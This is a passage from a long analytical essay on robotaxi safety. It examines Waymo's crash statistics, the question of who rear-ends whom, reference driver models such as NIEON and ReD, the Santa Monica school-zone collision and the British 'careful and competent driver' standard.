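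Even so, an assertive car depends more on recognising why others have stopped. A passive car that mistakes a police line for ordinary congestion will probably wait behind it anyway, but an assertive car that makes the same mistake creates a hazard if it looks for a way past. Waymo can therefore safely make its cars more assertive only where they can reliably tell a parked truck from a queue or a roadblock.

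### Better coordination or borrowed risk

Some of the new behaviour helps Waymo's cars coordinate with other drivers. When a car reaches a four-way stop first and goes first, it follows the convention other drivers expect, so they don't have to work out why it is waiting. Passing a parked truck also saves the drivers behind from waiting, although the car has to break a traffic rule to do it.

Other changes look more like human faults. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, argues that more humanlike driving undermines the safety case for robotaxis. Changing lanes without signalling supports that view, since it makes the car harder to predict and saves no time. Accelerating just behind a pedestrian saves perhaps a second, but leaves less room if the person stumbles or turns back. Many people do both, so a developer who used recordings of human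 driving to get human decisiveness could easily have copied these habits too.

The experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted automated cars to follow traffic rules as a moral baseline and also to behave like a predictable "good driver". These aims usually agree, but they conflict in the case of the delivery truck. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she rolls through stop signs when it is safe and dislikes waiting behind a Waymo car that stops fully on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk. In CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, said that self-driving cars should meet "a higher standard".

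Waymo's overall injury record cannot settle the question, because it combines miles driven in both styles. A more direct measure would be how often other road users brake hard or swerve for a Waymo car, in the same places and at similar traffic levels, before and after the change. If the new style mainly improves coordination, these reactions should become rarer, because people would have fewer hesitations to misread. If the cars are instead taking the kinds of risks human drivers take, the reactions should become more common, even if trips get faster. The cars' sensors already record the movements of nearby traffic, so Waymo could calculate and publish this rate.

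## Who hits whom in Waymo's crash record

A common objection to cautious robotaxis is that they make other people crash by braking early, hesitating or stopping in odd places. If so, other drivers should rear-end them more often per mile than they rear-end human-driven cars.

Early test data fitted this prediction. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, counted crashes of automated test cars in California from 2014 to early 2020. Other vehicles hit them from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for ordinary drivers whose own cars carried recording equipment and 6.6 times for those drivers in urban areas. Both counts included light bumps. The test cars were more likely to be hit while stopped than while moving, so Goodall suspected that the cause was more likely where and when they stopped than sudden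 braking. But those cars came from several companies, had people supervising them and ran much older software.

### The insurance institute's study

The main independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. It compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in 2021–2024 with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas. Both figures exclude freeways.

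The crashes were hard to compare because companies and people report them under different rules. For most of the period, federal rules required companies to report any physical contact. People generally have to report only crashes that cause an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and around half of all crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The three researchers therefore read the companies' reports and, ignoring damage to expensive sensors, decided whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads across all companies, they judged 159 to be at least possibly reportable, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

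That gives Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The figure depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They marked 25 of the 64 crashes as definitely reportable and the other 39 as "maybe". Counting only the 25 would lower Waymo's rate to 0.5, or 88% below the human rate, so including every "maybe" worked against Waymo. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes would raise its rate to 7.4, well above the human rate, but that comparison would be unfair because people rarely report trivial crashes such as a scraped bumper.

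The results also differ by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix (1.10 against 4.63), 71% lower in Los Angeles (1.16 against 4.01) and 35% lower in San Francisco (1.56 against 2.40). In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. The San Francisco comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city. The Phoenix comparison may overstate it, since Arizona's damage threshold for police reports was only $300, which adds minor crashes to the human count.

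### Hit less often, but in a larger share of crashes

Teoh and colleagues separated two-vehicle rear-end crashes by who hit whom. The table shows the rates of these crashes per million miles and their shares of all crashes.

| | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo share | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 20% | 11% |
| The car hit another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 3% | 11% |
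| All other crashes | 0.98 | 3.19 | 77% | 79% |
| Total | 1.28 | 4.06 | 100% | 100% |

Human drivers rear-end others and are rear-ended at equal rates, because every such crash has one car in front and one behind. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times.

Someone who looked only at the shares would conclude that Waymo's cars have a problem with rear impacts, which make up nearly twice as large a part of their crashes as of people's. The rates show that they were hit from behind 40% less often per mile. The share went up because other crashes fell even more. In general,

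$$\text{robotaxi share}=\text{human share}\times\frac{\text{robotaxi rate}/\text{human rate, this type}}{\text{robotaxi rate}/\text{human rate, all crashes}}$$

Rear impacts can make up a large share of a robotaxi's crashes even if it is hit from behind less often than human drivers are. Suppose a quarter of human crashes were rear impacts on the driver's own car. At 4.06 total crashes per million miles, that would be about 1.02 rear impacts per million miles. A robotaxi with a rate 40% lower would have 0.61, which is 48% of its total of 1.28. The actual human share is 10.7% (96,452 of 900,509 crashes), and the same calculation then gives a robotaxi share of about 20%.

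The 10.7% covers only crashes between two vehicles. With pile-ups included, rear-end crashes made up about 30% of both records (19 of Waymo's 64 crashes and 31% of the human drivers'), but Waymo's cars were nearly always the ones in front.

### Does the lower rate refute the objection?

The data rule out a large increase in how often Waymo's cars are hit from behind in crashes serious enough to report. With only 13 crashes, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 65% below the human rate to 3% above it. Chance could just barely explain the whole reduction, but a rate two or four times the human one, as in the early Californian tests, does not fit these data. The period also suits the question because it ended before Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025.

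A smaller effect is still possible. Human drivers are sometimes drunk or looking at a phone, and then they brake late and hard, which makes the car behind more likely to hit them. A robotaxi avoids those rear impacts, so it could cause a few new ones through needless stops and still have fewer than the human average. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attentive driver who never stopped without a reason had 0.20 rear impacts per million miles. Waymo's 0.26 would then include 0.06 provoked by its own driving, nearly a quarter of the total.

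The study also cannot show whether Waymo's cars are bumped lightly more often than cars driven by people. The researchers left out 209 of the 262 rear-end crashes in the companies' reports because they judged them too minor to involve the police. Waymo estimates that in 41% of the crashes it has to report to the regulator, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Bumps of this kind made up much of the early Californian record, and there is no good current figure for how often they happen to human drivers. Hesitant driving might still cause many minor collisions that damage other road users' vehicles but don't appear in the comparison.

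*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares federal crash reports on driverless cars from all companies with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it. With Waymo left out, the figure was about one in seven, though from very few crashes. Jang also looked at how the cars were moving for signs of provoked crashes. Driverless cars were stationary in 52% of the rear-end crashes in which they were hit, compared with 65% for human-driven cars in the same position. If strange stops were provoking these crashes, one might expect the driverless cars to have been stationary more often than the human-driven ones.

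Jang takes this as a lack of evidence that driving style raises the risk of being hit. The figure is evidence against unnecessary long stops as a cause, but it is weak evidence about sudden braking, because a car that brakes hard is often still moving when the driver behind reaches it. In other crash types, the robotaxis were stationary much more often than human-driven cars. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, they were stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Some may have stopped sensibly to let someone past and others may have blocked the road, but the federal data do not distinguish between the two.

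### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a larger comparison that covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. The company's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it expects for human drivers. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off.

The human benchmark starts with police records and official mileage for the counties where Waymo operates, restricted to passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense districts. It also raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police. If 68 recorded crashes represent 100 real ones, this correction for underreporting raises the benchmark by nearly half. Without it, the benchmark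 would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74%.

The weighting matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and its reported reduction is 90%. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate for the wider San Francisco area at 1.27. A benchmark weighted to the streets Waymo uses is better in principle, but the human figure then depends partly on a model. Waymo's rate of 0.67 in the city would still be 47% lower than 1.27, and this is a strict comparison because Waymo counts every alleged injury, including those not reported to police.

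Rear-end crashes again fell less than other kinds. Waymo's cars were in 88 that involved an injury, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from the human benchmark. They were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. As a result, rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The rear-end figures include both crashes where the Waymo was hit and crashes where it hit another vehicle.

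These numbers put a rough limit on how many crashes Waymo's caution could be causing. Even if its driving style had caused all 88 rear-end crashes, which is very unlikely, that would be less than a quarter of the 389 intersection crashes that the benchmark predicts and that did not happen. Caution can't explain all 389, since robotaxis also avoid the crashes that human drivers cause by running red lights while reading text messages. But waiting for a safe gap before turning across traffic probably explains some of them. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes.

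### Seventy-eight serious crashes

Totals don't show whether a particular stop was sensible. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a reporter read Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes involving its driverless cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

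In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of these and moving in 13. In six it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, in four it had stopped for a passenger to get in or out, and in one a speeding car hit a line of stopped cars. In another 12 crashes someone hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in 12 more someone drove into a moving one. In two crashes, nothing touched the Waymo. The other four were harder to assign.

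Stopping at a red light is normal, so most of the 24 look like inattention by the driver behind. Stop signs are less clear, because where people habitually roll through them, a driver may expect the car ahead to do the same and hit it when it stops completely. The review does not give separate numbers for signs and lights, so it cannot show how often this happened.

When Waymo's car did seem to make a mistake, it was nearly always too cautious or stopped in the wrong place. One car stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and someone ran into the back of it. Another began to move, then stopped again and switched on its hazard lights, for reasons Waymo did not explain. A third braked for a dog in Phoenix, perhaps too suddenly for the driver behind. In Arizona a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but still ran over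 his foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. That car needed to move, although stopping after a collision is normally right. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi made matters much worse by pulling over with a woman trapped underneath.

At least one Waymo was hit while stopped in a no-stopping zone. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Understanding AI that one could ask whether stopping there was lawful or whether a taxi would have done the same. The second question is about humanlike driving, and the answer may well be yes even if the stop was unlawful, since taxi drivers often stop where they should not and other drivers know it.

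Only one case suggested too little caution. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The car had been going 17 mph, below the 25 mph limit, and had braked to 6 mph when it hit the child. Waymo says a person could not have braked as quickly. But the car was only 40 feet from a 15 mph zone, and a careful driver might have slowed down before any child appeared.

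Waymo wrote all of these accounts, and its wording can influence readers. Jang used a language model to sort companies' crash narratives and told it to judge who hit whom only from the points of contact. The model recognised only 7 of 26 crashes in which separate damage data showed that the automated car had done the hitting. A reporter may read more critically than that model, but can still learn only what the text contains. The accounts are good evidence of which vehicle hit which, but poorer evidence of whether a Waymo had a good reason to brake.

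### The stop on US 101

One of the two crashes that involved no contact with a Waymo best shows how a stopped car can endanger others. According to Waymo's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a driverless Waymo in San Francisco went up a ramp on a rainy morning in October 2025, halted at the stop sign where the ramp meets the freeway, then drove about 30 metres along the right-hand lane and stopped. There was no shoulder to pull onto. Understanding AI reports that a routing error had sent the car onto US 101, although it was not yet cleared for freeways.

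Two buses and two cars came up the ramp and got past. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV entered, moved into the next lane to go around the Waymo and hit the side of a pickup truck already there. The pickup went out of control, broke through the barrier and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in it complained of back pain. The Waymo's passenger got out, and the car continued along the freeway by itself.

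The SUV's driver moved into an occupied lane, and so was at fault under Mobileye's rules or most traffic codes. But the Waymo had made the manoeuvre much harder. Suppose the SUV pulled away from the stop sign at 3 m/s² and traffic in the next lane was moving at 72 km/h. With a clear lane, its driver could match that speed after 67 metres and then look for a gap. With a car parked 30 metres ahead, the driver had at most four and a half seconds to find a gap and would merge at no more than 48 km/h. Four drivers merged successfully, but each new arrival faced the same problem, so the overall risk of a crash grew the longer the Waymo stood there.

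None of the crash rates above includes this event. It happened after the insurance institute's study period, and Waymo's comparison leaves out both freeway crashes and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo states that its analysis accounts for the danger of unexpected stops, but it does so only when someone hits the stopped car, not when two other vehicles hit each other while avoiding it. The same rule applies to human drivers, because police records also leave out vehicles that were not hit. Even so, the statistics miss a kind of harm that is part of the objection to cautious cars. Such crashes were 2 of the 78 in the review, which suggests that the gap is small, though a company may never learn of a crash that happens behind its car after the car has driven on.

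### Who the human drivers are

Waymo's cars drive on a particular mix of roads. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, although almost a quarter of the human records didn't include the limit. Crashes on slower streets tend to be milder. Neither comparison includes freeways, where Waymo has since had its most persistent trouble.

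Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes nobody was in the car, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers in how often a serious enough crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in crashes that set off airbags is just as large. This is good support for an overall reduction, but not for the exact size of the injury reduction.

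Deaths are too rare to compare. At the human rate in the institute's data, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo's cars had none over that distance, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have none about a third of the time. At the same rate, 271 million miles would produce about six, and Waymo considers its mileage too low to give a separate figure for deaths.

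The rates apply only to Waymo. Cruise, Zoox and Tesla have not published comparable mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate theirs. David Harkey, the institute's president, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but warns that federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

The main limitation is that both benchmarks describe the average driver. Neither shows whether Waymo drives better than a careful and competent driver, whose crash rate might also be far below 4.06. Police records can sometimes show that a driver in a crash was drunk or distracted, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Without that mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate for careful drivers, so Waymo compares its cars with a modelled careful driver instead.

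## A computer model of the careful driver as the yardstick

Regulators and Waymo use reference driver models, which simulate a careful driver. Such a model starts from a dangerous moment, such as another car cutting in, and calculates when and how a careful human would respond. If the simulated driver avoids the crash and the automated car does not, the car has fallen short of the standard. This comparison works for a single event, whereas measuring a crash rate takes millions of miles of driving.

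### A driver built from fixed delays

*UN Regulation No. 157*, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe wrote for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, includes a simple model of this kind. The model covers three events: a vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals another one, or the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The regulation requires the automated car to avoid only the crashes that a "competent and careful" human driver could prevent.

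In a cut-in, the simulated driver starts judging the risk when the other vehicle drifts more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, since vehicles normally wander up to that far. The driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver never steers, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away at the current closing speed.

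Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car travelling at 40 km/h starts to cut in ahead of it. The gap shrinks by 6.4 m before the simulated driver brakes, by 2.9 m while the braking builds up, and by another 0.7 m before the speeds match. The simulated driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 m to avoid a crash. If the automated car crashes after a cut-in at 12 m, it fails the standard, but a crash after a cut-in at 8 m counts as unpreventable. The regulation notes that a machine may be able to avoid some of these unpreventable crashes, but does not require it to.

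Anyone can check such a calculation by hand, but real drivers do not have one fixed reaction time. They brake sooner when the car ahead is close and later when they have more time. The regulation offers a second driver model as an alternative guide. When researchers ran both models on 38 real near-crashes involving cut-ins, one generally braked later than the human drivers had and crashed in three cases where the humans had not, while the other generally braked much earlier than the humans.

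### When the clock starts

Waymo's first reference model, NIEON, describes a **n**on-**i**mpaired driver with **e**yes **on** the conflict. It replaces the fixed reaction delay with one that depends on how suddenly the danger develops.

A reaction time needs a starting point, and real traffic often lacks an obvious one. A car drifting across the centre line, for example, shows signs of trouble long before the danger is plain. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the approach behind NIEON, which measures reaction time from the moment something first contradicts what the driver expected and models the driver as responding once enough surprising evidence has accumulated.

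Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that NIEON reduces this to a straight line fitted to human drivers who were watching the road:

$$T=b+m\,r$$

Here $T$ is the response time, $r$ is the time the surprising evidence takes to build up, and $b$ and $m$ are constants. With invented values of $b=0.5$ s and $m=0.6$, a driver responds in about 0.7 s to a car that shoots out within 0.3 s, and in 1.7 s to one that drifts over for two seconds.

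Changing $b$ is much like choosing a quicker or slower percentile of human drivers. Waymo sets $b$ lower for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, which makes the standard stricter where injuries are likely to be worse.

NIEON is better than any real person in two respects. It never looks away from the road, which every human driver sometimes does. Waymo also simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, whereas a person has to pick one without knowing how it will turn out.

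To pass, Waymo's system must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON within each group of similar scenarios, though it may do worse in individual scenarios. The collision count excludes impacts to the rear of the car or while it is stationary, because NIEON would have been hit in those cases too. Kusano and colleagues also do not estimate whether an emergency stop would lead other vehicles to crash. The test therefore provides little evidence about the complaint that cautious robotaxis cause crashes behind them.

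### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

Waymo's researchers have also compared the system with NIEON on real crashes. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move with Waymo's system, and then with NIEON.

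In 16 simulated conflicts, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. NIEON made another five less severe and failed to improve one. Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

A difference of two conflicts is too small to show that Waymo's system prevents more crashes in general. The injury result is more impressive, since the system left 7% of the risk, less than half of the 16% that NIEON left. But that result depends on at most ten conflicts, because both drivers avoided the crash in at least six. The paper reports a lower injury risk for Waymo's system in every event, but this can only be true of the conflicts in which at least one of the two crashed.

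Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun. Their simulations test only the second. A driver who anticipated the danger and slowed down early might have avoided some of the 16 conflicts.

### How ReD works

NIEON's main contribution is to predict when a driver responds. Waymo's newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), also simulates how the driver chooses a manoeuvre and changes it as events unfold. Schumann, Engström and colleagues presented ReD in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). Four of the seven authors work at Waymo and the other three at Delft University of Technology.

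Active inference is a neuroscience theory that living things act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, that means staying in the lane, keeping up speed and not crashing. ReD repeats the following steps every 0.2 s.

**Updating beliefs.** The simulated driver holds 75 guesses about where the other car is and how it is moving. It corrects them using what a person could see, including how large the other car looks and how fast it appears to grow. The driver cannot detect growth slower than the paper's threshold. For a car 1.72 m wide, this means the driver cannot tell that the car is getting closer until the closing speed reaches about 11 km/h at a distance of 50 m, or 45 km/h at 100 m.

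The program predicts what the other car will do by running each guess forward six seconds, with random changes in steering and speed. It gives more weight to futures in which the other driver obeys the rules, because a driver who reacted to every possible swerve would brake for every oncoming car. Once the other car breaks a rule, for example by crossing the centre line, the program stops giving those futures extra weight.

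**Accumulating surprise.** The program compares the value of the driver's current plan with the best value possible. The shortfall, $\epsilon_t$, is the surprise, and it adds to a running total:

$$E_t=E_{t-1}+\lambda\,\epsilon_t$$

The driver keeps the current plan until $E_t$ reaches 1, then makes a new one. If a danger adds 0.25 to $E_t$ at each step, the driver replans after 0.8 s, compared with 2 s if it adds only 0.1.

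**Choosing a manoeuvre.** The program draws 100 random plans, keeps the best ten, draws new plans similar to those, and repeats this for ten rounds. It selects the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G=\sum_{\tau}\big(-g_{\text{pragmatic}}-g_{\text{epistemic}}\big)$$

The sum covers the next six seconds. The pragmatic value measures how well the expected outcome matches the driver's preferences. The epistemic value is higher for plans that would give the driver useful information, such as a view around an obstacle. In the published settings, a collision at a relative speed of 36 km/h scores −10,000, leaving the road −15,000, and driving on a lane line or on the wrong side −1,000. The modelled driver will therefore cross a line to avoid a crash, but tends to stay on the road.

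The program also allows 0.2 s for moving a foot between the pedals. In one run, the simulated driver was following 1.5 s behind another car, both at 54 km/h, when the car ahead braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 s to notice, 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 s to change pedals, a total of 1.4 s.

### A realistic driver also crashes

Schumann and colleagues adjusted 13 of the model's settings by hand to match human behaviour in two scenarios. For a car braking ahead, they used earlier studies of when and how hard people brake. For an oncoming car that strays across the centre line, they used a driving-simulator experiment in Leeds with 21 or 22 human responses for each of three paths. They then kept the same settings and tested the model on a third scenario, from a Canadian simulator, in which a car turns right on red without giving way. The model's median response times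 were mostly within 0.2 s of the human ones, which is good evidence that it generalises beyond the data used to tune it.

The model also reproduced human failures. When the oncoming car came at them at a shallow angle, most participants in Leeds crashed because they could not tell which way it would go. The simulated driver crashed in 82% of runs. Having it evaluate ten times as many plans cut this to 52%, and a version that made a single firm prediction of the other car's path avoided every crash. Schumann and colleagues rejected that version because people do not drive like that. They also point out that its early swerve worked only because the other car kept coming. If that car had turned back into its own lane, the swerve might have caused a collision.

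Making a model a more accurate description of human drivers can therefore make it an easier safety standard to beat. An automated car that crashed in four out of five of these head-on encounters would match ReD. NIEON, which is assigned the best of three manoeuvres with hindsight, might be a stricter standard in the same situation.

The evidence suggests that ReD behaves like a typical person who is paying attention in a driving simulator. This is a more modest benchmark than the "careful and competent" human driver Waymo describes, because typical people are not always careful. In one version of the Canadian scenario, about a tenth of the participants crashed without any visible reaction.

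### The Santa Monica collision

Waymo publicly used a reference model after the Santa Monica collision of 23 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The Waymo car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school at about 8:30 am and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. The car, now empty, was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

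According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo said that, by its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model was presumably NIEON, because ReD had not yet come out. The difference matters a great deal to the child because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

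If both drivers brake at 7.6 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.3 m and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 m. The simulated human therefore starts braking about 2.1 m later, a delay of less than 0.3 s at 17 mph. Waymo's figure is plausible, but it assumes that the human was also driving at 17 mph.

### The speed before the danger appears

Critics of the comparison object to that assumption. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, which draws on a visit to the site, argues that cars should creep past the school at drop-off time, and that an ordinary driver doing so might have done better than the robotaxi. The post also says the car was speeding, but it had already left the 15 mph zone and was driving legally, though not necessarily carefully.

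A small reduction in speed would have been enough. Speed lost in braking follows $v_{\text{impact}}^2=v_0^2-2aD$, where $v_0$ is the speed before braking, $a$ the deceleration and $D$ the braking distance. The braking that took the car from 17 mph to 6 would have stopped it completely from any speed up to

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 16\text{ mph}$$

At 15 mph, the limit that had applied just down the road, the car would have stopped short of the girl. Calculating back from Waymo's 14 mph, I find that a driver with the simulated human's reaction time would also have stopped in time from an approach speed of 12 mph. A person driving 5 mph slower could thus have done better than the machine, despite reacting later.

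The Regulation 157 values show the effect at higher speeds. The regulation's driver model is for motorways, so applying it to a child in the road is only an illustration. The table compares the model's human driver with a machine that brakes just as hard but reacts in 0.2 s.

| Driver | Speed | Distance before braking | Stopping distance, full braking at once | Stopping distance, with 0.6 s build-up |
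|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 30 km/h | 9.6 m | 14.2 m | 16.5 m |
| Machine | 50 km/h | 2.8 m | 15.5 m | 19.5 m |
| Human | 50 km/h | 16.0 m | 28.7 m | 32.7 m |

If a child steps out 16.5 m ahead, the human driving at 30 km/h stops just in time, while the machine driving at 50 km/h hits the child at about 24 km/h. The machine would still appear to be a large success when compared with a reference model that starts at the same speed as the machine, because a human driving at 50 km/h would have barely begun to brake before reaching the child.

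Because it reacts faster, the machine could drive at 45 km/h and still stop in the same distance as the human driving at 30. But it would then be using its whole advantage to save time, and it would still be more dangerous than the human when someone appears very close. If a child steps out 5 m ahead, the human hits them at 30 km/h and the machine at 44.

### Official findings so far

The federal investigators are looking at the car's approach as well as its braking. NHTSA's notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), says that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The investigation will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school and the time of day, how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, and what the car did after the impact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation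 After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records show one earlier case of a Waymo car making contact with a child.

Neither agency has published a conclusion. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary account in March. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), published in November, mentions the regulator's Santa Monica inquiry but reports no outcome.

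### Whether ReD can model anticipation

Waymo answers the general objection by saying that ReD can model "proactive avoidance", in which a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. The framework does allow this. An earlier version simulated routine driving past objects that block the view, and the epistemic value gives the simulated driver a reason to act cautiously until it can see more. ReD also models a preference for keeping enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly.

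The published version, however, is not yet ready for a case like Santa Monica. It sets the driver's preferred speed to the speed at which the simulation begins, so in a run that started at 17 mph, the preferred speed would be 17 mph. Schumann and colleagues also say that the model does not properly represent how people perceive something crossing their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street, and that it needs a better way to reason about several road users hidden behind obstacles. They tested it only on conflicts with a single other vehicle.

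To model a careful driver on a street beside a school at drop-off time, researchers would have to choose the driver's preferred speed. They could measure how fast people drive there, but the average would include parents in a hurry. They could record only drivers they consider careful, but then their own idea of care would determine the result. Developers who train a policy on selected human recordings face the same choice.

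### Who should choose the model

Waymo helped create both NIEON and ReD, adjusts their settings, selects the test scenarios and publishes the results. Small adjustments can make a large difference. In the Santa Monica calculation, a simulated human who reacted a tenth of a second sooner would have hit the girl at about 12 mph, and one who reacted a tenth of a second later would have hit her at about 16 mph. In ReD, moderate changes to $\lambda$, which controls how quickly surprise builds up, can add seconds to the model's error in matching human response times.

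There are good reasons for Waymo to be involved. It has detailed recordings of conflicts that few outsiders could collect, and it has published its methods in journals where other researchers can criticise them. Kusano and colleagues say that Waymo makes NIEON's settings stricter over time. Waymo is also discussing reference models with regulators and the engineering association SAE, and it has released ReD's research code under a non-commercial licence. Academics may use the code to benchmark cars in published research, but rival companies cannot freely use it in their own development.

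Manufacturers can still try to influence the choice when governments make it. The document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* shows that two industry bodies, CLEPA and OICA, submitted "concerns" about the regulation's proposed performance model in July 2021. But their objections are on the public record, and a manufacturer cannot change the regulation's 0.75 s figure after seeing how its own car performed.

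A public body could combine the two approaches by adopting a detailed model such as ReD but fixing the settings itself before any company runs its tests. It would need to set the approach speed as well as the response time, since the Santa Monica collision shows that a few miles per hour can matter more than a few tenths of a second. For individual crashes, an independent investigator could run the calculation. The NTSB already has video of the Santa Monica collision from the car and a school camera, so it could check Waymo's 14 mph figure and calculate what would have happened if an attentive person had approached more slowly.

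## The British and UN standard of a careful and competent driver

British law uses the careful and competent driver as a safety standard but gives no formula for it. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The Act defines "safely" loosely as driving to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Its second section, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State to write principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

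The phrase "careful and competent driver" comes from the law on human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) calls it the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. Driving below that standard is careless driving. Courts apply the standard to one driver's conduct after the event, but the minister has to apply it to a machine in advance.

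In June 2026 the Department for Transport set out ten draft principles in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS. In October the department had yet to analyse the responses, as the trade body techUK reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, and it had published no reply. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final text, which the responsible minister plans to put before them in 2027 (Lightwood, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

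Uber and the British company Wayve have offered self-driving taxi rides in London since 3 September 2026, with a safety driver at the wheel, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026). A separate pilot scheme allows cars with nobody at the wheel. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* explains that applicants must already show that their cars are at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

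### Three candidate standards

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. They considered three safety standards for a self-driving car: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault collision, or safer overall than the average driver.

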